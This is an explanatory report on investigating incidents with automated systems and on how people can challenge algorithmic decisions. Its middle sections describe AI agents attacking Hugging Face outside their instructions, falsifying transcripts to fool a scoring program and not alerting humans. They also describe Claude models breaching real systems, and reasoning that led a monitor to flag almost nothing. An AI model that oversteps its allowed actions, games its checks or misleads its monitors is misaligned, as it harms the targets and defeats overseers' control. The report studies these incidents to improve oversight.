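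The missing evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla* came from the car. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

The car had sent video and sensor data to Tesla shortly after the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla said it could not find the data, but a specialist working for the victims' side recovered it from the car's computer. Their lawyers used it to argue that the software had detected obstacles ahead and the car had kept going.

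In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla, bringing the total against the company to about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal. The jury also heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, so nobody can tell how much the recovered data influenced the result.

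### Twelve hundred agents and six days on site

An incident involving agents can leave far more text than anyone can read. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated through an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

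The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To test whether these were complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

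OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search for use of the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked another six to an agent in the set. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the activity. The fuller set also allowed them to correct misinterpretations. For example, they had mistaken an agent's name, which recurred in the messages, for a project phase.

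The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen the current time, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

Agents had also falsified some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained commands or outputs that did not match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests that the agents had run to try to fool the program that scored their work. The investigators' first search for deception had missed these cases, and the later search might have missed subtler ones.

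To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had a language model read the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
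| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. This differs from the usual account of the incident, such as The Decoder's report on OpenAI's first disclosure, which described the aim as stealing solutions. But written reasoning can omit what determined an action, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. They also could not test the motives by replay, because OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents and the investigators could not query it.

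The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the transcript reading, although the same model had run about 5% of the agents under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-looking description of a harmful software change, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Having another company's model reread a sample would have been a sensible check.

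The evidence that the agents breached their instructions is stronger than the evidence about their motives. The instructions allowed them to attack their assigned target only through one specified weakness, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did. People also contributed to the problem, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets could not be solved as instructed.

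OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They said it had not, except where they noted otherwise.

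They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. While drafting, they also worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Anthropic corrects its own account

Anthropic investigated its own models and had to revise its first finding about their motives. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic treated the incidents largely as operational failures. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and some of their written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation.

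In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It had also missed a fourth incident, because its July search of about 141,000 transcripts left out a set in which models had internet access. Staff found that set while collecting material for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

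Unlike METR, Anthropic could run the models involved. Its researchers returned to particular points in three of the incidents, changed the evidence the model saw, and measured what it did next.

| Model | What the original record suggested | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It believed the internet was simulated | Added signs that the internet was real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
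| Claude Opus 4.7 | It knew the target was real but thought it was part of the exercise | Added a record of a real business | It continued in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same | Added a notice that access was forbidden | It continued in 23% |
| Internal research model | It stopped when it recognised a real company | None | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% |

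These results distinguish between explanations that the transcripts alone could not. Opus 4.7's conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission, while weak evidence that the situation was real made little difference to Mythos 5's conduct. The research model apparently stopped by luck, although its decision looks responsible in the transcript.

Another test suggested that Mythos 5 was biased in how it interpreted the evidence. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said this about only 1%. However, when researchers added an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, so its belief had some influence on its actions. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into text gave weak signs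 of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

The edited transcripts were artificial, and most still contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. Language models also graded many of the results. Anthropic did not find a definite cause in the models' training.

Written reasoning can mislead the people and programs that review it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the system to classify everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the system flagged about 50%. Investigators could guard against this by reading an agent's actions before its explanations.

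The comparison with duties is harder here than in the OpenAI case because none of the four prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. A fault in the test setup had also left the internet connection open. In the fourth incident, the model tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. An inquiry that examined only the model's conduct would miss the people responsible for those faults.

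### Who controls access

| Investigation | Who led it | How they obtained records | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | NTSB | Legal powers and Uber's cooperation | NTSB |
| Cruise collision | Regulators and prosecutors, with a separate inquiry by Cruise's lawyers | Compulsory reports, legal demands and Cruise's own files | The authorities, and Cruise for its lawyers' report |
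| *Benavides v. Tesla* | The victims' lawyers and experts | Court-ordered disclosure and recovery from the car | The court |
| OpenAI agents | METR and Redwood Research staff | Agreement with OpenAI | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Claude incidents | Anthropic | Its own systems | Anthropic |

The NTSB had the best combination of independence and access. US law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate but leaves victims to build their own case. The Tesla plaintiffs were independent but lacked important data for years. Anthropic had the fullest access and could run the most informative experiments, but it was judging its own products.

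Even with legal powers to demand data, investigators have to know what to ask for. Cruise's regulators had such powers, but at first they did not know about the vehicle's second movement. An outside investigator should therefore be able to choose how to search a company's records. The OpenAI investigation improved greatly once the transcripts came from a simple search for use of the message board.

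METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader than its arrangement with OpenAI, though Anthropic still had to agree to all the terms. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, allows employees to share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with the option of an extension.

In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how an agent's motives arose from its training. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. METR's *Updates* summarises its October argument that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR has also proposed a way to better inform the public about the risk of losing control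 of advanced AI. It has no legal power to demand internal transcripts, so a company can still prevent it from investigating by refusing access.

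## Enabling an affected person to challenge a decision

METR could negotiate with OpenAI for access to transcripts, but a person refused a loan, a job or home care usually has only a letter. To challenge the refusal, they have to understand it, check whether it is correct and get someone to change it. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her credit history is too short. That explains the refusal, but to check it she needs to see the bank's record, which shows two years of history when she has twelve. To get the refusal changed, she needs someone at the bank who will look at her evidence and has the power to approve the loan.

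Many explanations offer what computer scientists call recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better result next time, such as paying off a car loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes the decision was right, while someone who contests it believes it was wrong. One explanation seldom serves both purposes. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that evidence of discrimination tends to concern things people cannot easily change, such as race or age.

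According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), EU law has required since C-203/22 that people receive an explanation sufficient to check and contest the result, but neither that right to an explanation nor Article 86 of the AI Act expressly lets them test the system.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, identifies five failures that can block a challenge, each with its own remedy.

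| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A lender refuses an application and gives no reason | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | The lender blames a short credit history, but the applicant cannot see what it recorded | Access to evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | A courier can prove that the software misread their delivery times, but the company hears no appeals | A right of appeal |
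| A forum without standards | A panel reviews a refusal of home care, but nobody has decided what counts as a mistake | Published criteria |
| Standards without remedies | A credit agency admits an error and leaves the record as it was | A duty to correct it |

Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on opacity and neglect the other four. A bank can explain its scores very well and still forbid its appeals staff to overturn them.

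### Evidence and outcomes in 168 legal cases

To find out whether access to evidence matters, Stewart compiled 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had been resolved. A case counted as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the claimant, an injunction or a formal finding by a regulator. Success therefore did not always mean that the decision about an individual was reversed.

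| Claimant's access to evidence | Successes among resolved cases |
|---|---|
| Full | 45 of 51 |
| Partial | 56 of 58 |
| None | 1 of 11 |

Overall, 101 of 109 cases with access succeeded (93%). In the one success without access, public outcry and pressure from legislators led California to reverse mass lockouts from a benefits system. All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

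The quality of the explanation was not associated with success. Among cases with access, 94% succeeded when the organisation had given a detailed explanation, 92% when it had given a partial one, and 94% when it had given none. All four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These figures do not establish that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to decline cases they cannot prove, and defendants often settle when they face damaging documents. A judge may also order disclosure because a case already looks strong, so access is then partly a result of the case going well. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, but they can choose which cases to bring. Because nearly everyone with access succeeded, the quality of explanations could have had little effect on the success rate.

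Some claimants without access to evidence lost for other reasons. In the notes, Stewart attributes three failed claims against Uber and Lyft to arbitration agreements, which suggests that those claimants lacked a forum as well as evidence.

The counts are also unreliable. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave 47 the same access rating. This suggests the coding was consistent, but another researcher might have rated the cases differently. One table has 10 failures without access and another has 12, while the published list of cases has 13. The list also has 94 successes in 101 cases with access, instead of 101 in 109. The difference in success rates between cases with and without access is large in every version, but it depends on how Stewart classified access, which is debatable even in the paper's two main illustrations.

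### Loomis and iTutorGroup

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the judge cited his high scores as one reason for refusing probation. The program's developer, Northpointe, kept secret how the program weighed the factors behind its scores. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

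Eric Loomis lost his case in the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court held that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could dispute the scores using other information. He could have spotted an incorrect arrest count, for example, but could not have found out how much each arrest added to his score. The court ordered that future reports include warnings to judges about the secret weights, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin and possible bias against minority offenders. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they give the defendant no new evidence.

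The trial judge said after the sentencing that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Loomis had no way to test the judge's statement. If it was true, even proof that the score was wrong would not have helped him.

Stewart classifies Loomis as having had no access, but Loomis saw his scores and many of the inputs, which better fits the paper's definition of partial access. Stewart also says the court considered the opacity of COMPAS "a significant problem". The phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who was describing the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS. She thought her colleagues had been wrong to turn down Northpointe's offer of a brief on how COMPAS worked.

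In the second case, a woman over 55 applied to teach for iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, and its software rejected her immediately. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth, and the company offered her an interview, according to the complaint quoted by Legal Dive. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US workplace discrimination law, sued the company in 2022, alleging that the software rejected all women aged 55 or over and all men aged 60 or over. According to the EEOC, the company turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

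iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled in 2023 for $365,000. The settlement bars it from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. If the company starts hiring in the United States again, it must also invite the rejected applicants to interview, the EEOC said.

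Stewart classifies this as a case with full access. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record shows that the parties settled before they were due to exchange evidence about the rejected applicants. The EEOC presumably obtained some data during its own investigation, since it could count those applicants.

The applicant's experiment worked because the system was simple. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the software required a date of birth and applied a fixed age cut-off. She could also apply twice, whereas Loomis could not have his score recalculated with one fewer arrest.

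### Querying a system with altered inputs

Stewart proposes giving everyone a formal version of that experiment. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to the same version of the model and see the scores. If the organisation had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person. Huang and Grote also propose allowing people a limited number of queries. With an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the organisation chooses which changes to report and can leave out any that would embarrass it.

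Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 0.80, and refuses a woman who scores 0.73. It gives her low income and short credit history as the reasons. She submits these queries:

| Query | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Application unchanged | 0.73 | Refused |
| Monthly income of €2,750 instead of €2,150 | 0.81 | Approved |
| Credit history of six years instead of three | 0.77 | Refused |
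| Different name | 0.73 | Refused |
| Address in a neighbouring district | 0.82 | Approved |

As in a replay, scoring the unchanged application is a way to check the test itself, because any score other than 0.73 would suggest that the test used a different model or different data from the original decision.

The second query shows that the model would have approved her with an income of €2,750, but she also needs a payslip to prove that she earns that much. With both, she has a strong case. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision maker could reject such a case only by doubting its own model.

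The address query shows an influence that the bank did not mention, but it does not prove discrimination. The district might stand in for ethnicity, or it might carry information that the bank may lawfully use. Under Stewart's proposal, a change that crosses the threshold is grounds for an appeal, and the bank must then justify the difference. Huang and Grote similarly distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision.

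The score stayed the same under a different name, but this is only weakly reassuring. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were both. Testing every combination of five such characteristics takes 31 queries, and testing six takes 63, which is more than Stewart would allow.

None of these queries can show whether she would repay the loan, whether 0.80 is a reasonable threshold, or whether it is fair to judge people by the length of their credit history. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. A query could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his bipolar disorder caused the poor result and would not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support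 this, but another applicant might have none.

Some decisions can be reversed because of evidence that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts of the work. Disagreement between equally good models is another ground for reversal. If a bank trains 100 such models and 35 would approve an applicant whom the other 65 would refuse, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about that applicant, assuming the data are correct. The applicant cannot discover this disagreement by querying one model, so the bank would have to report it.

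### Gaming, secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies may fear that applicants will use queries to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries reveal little about a complex model. Stewart also cites fair housing testing in the United States, in which testers submit paired applications that differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. This testing has operated since 1968 without the gaming that people predicted. The argument about 50 queries is only partly convincing, because seven are enough to find the cut-off for one input with 100 possible values. But an applicant who learns that an income of €2,750 is enough still has to produce a payslip, so checking documents is a better defence than limiting queries.

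For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests, because criminals would gain from knowing what goes undetected. Companies could also cheat by making a model behave better during tests, so regulators would need to run their own unannounced tests.

Queries return scores but not the formula, which protects most of a trade secret. Loomis could have learned how much his arrests affected his score without seeing Northpointe's weights. Competitors might still pool many people's queries to copy a model, so Stewart suggests limiting queries across applications and watching for coordinated patterns.

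Altering your own data doesn't expose anyone else's. Stewart also wants people to be able to compare their treatment with that of similar applicants, but this carries more risk because a close match might be identifiable. An independent body could make the comparison and report only the result.

Stewart expects few people to use the right. Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, roughly one for every 25 consumers with active credit, at a cost of $5 to $10 each. Stewart uses such figures to estimate that testing would add less than 10% to the cost of deployment. This estimate may be too low for agents built on hosted language models, because their decisions are harder to replay.

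Many people would not know what to test. Stewart proposes a standard set of 10 to 15 queries that runs on request, a plain-language report, and publicly funded testers for harder cases. An employer can also test before it rejects anyone. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that makes two queries per decision and sends suspicious rejections to a person before they become final. This spares applicants the work of testing, but the employer decides what to look for.

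### What the deployer should hand over

A deployer that wants people to be able to challenge its decisions should send most of the following with the refusal, on paper or online as the person prefers. An adviser may also want the data as a file.

| What to provide | Form | What the person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts used, and the source of each | A list with space to correct every entry | Find a wrong income or someone else's debt |
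| The score, threshold, model version and main reasons | One page in plain language | See how far short they fell, and why |
| Results of standard altered-input tests | A short table, with a way to request more queries | Test their own suspicions |
| Grounds on which the deployer reverses decisions | A published list that includes new evidence | Know what they have to prove |
| A reviewer with authority to reverse the decision | A named contact, telephone number and deadline | Reach someone who can act |
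| The result of the review | A letter with reasons and the next place to appeal | Get the correction, or go to a regulator or court |

For someone responding to an AI recommendation, a contact's telephone number may be as useful as test results. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about AI recommendations and identified 60 actions the interviewees wanted to take in response. Some of these actions took place outside the software, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. The interviewees were professionals who use such systems, so people affected by a decision may have other needs.

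The reviewer must be able to consider evidence that the model never received and to override the model's score, even when an outside provider supplied it. Rerunning the model on the same data is not a review. If waiting could harm someone, as when a system cuts a disabled person's home care, the deployer should keep the existing care in place until the reviewer decides.

If the reviewer finds that the bank's software misread a payslip, the bank should decide the application again using the correct income and correct the figure everywhere it sent the wrong one. It should then look for other applicants whose payslips the software misread, since most of them will not have complained.
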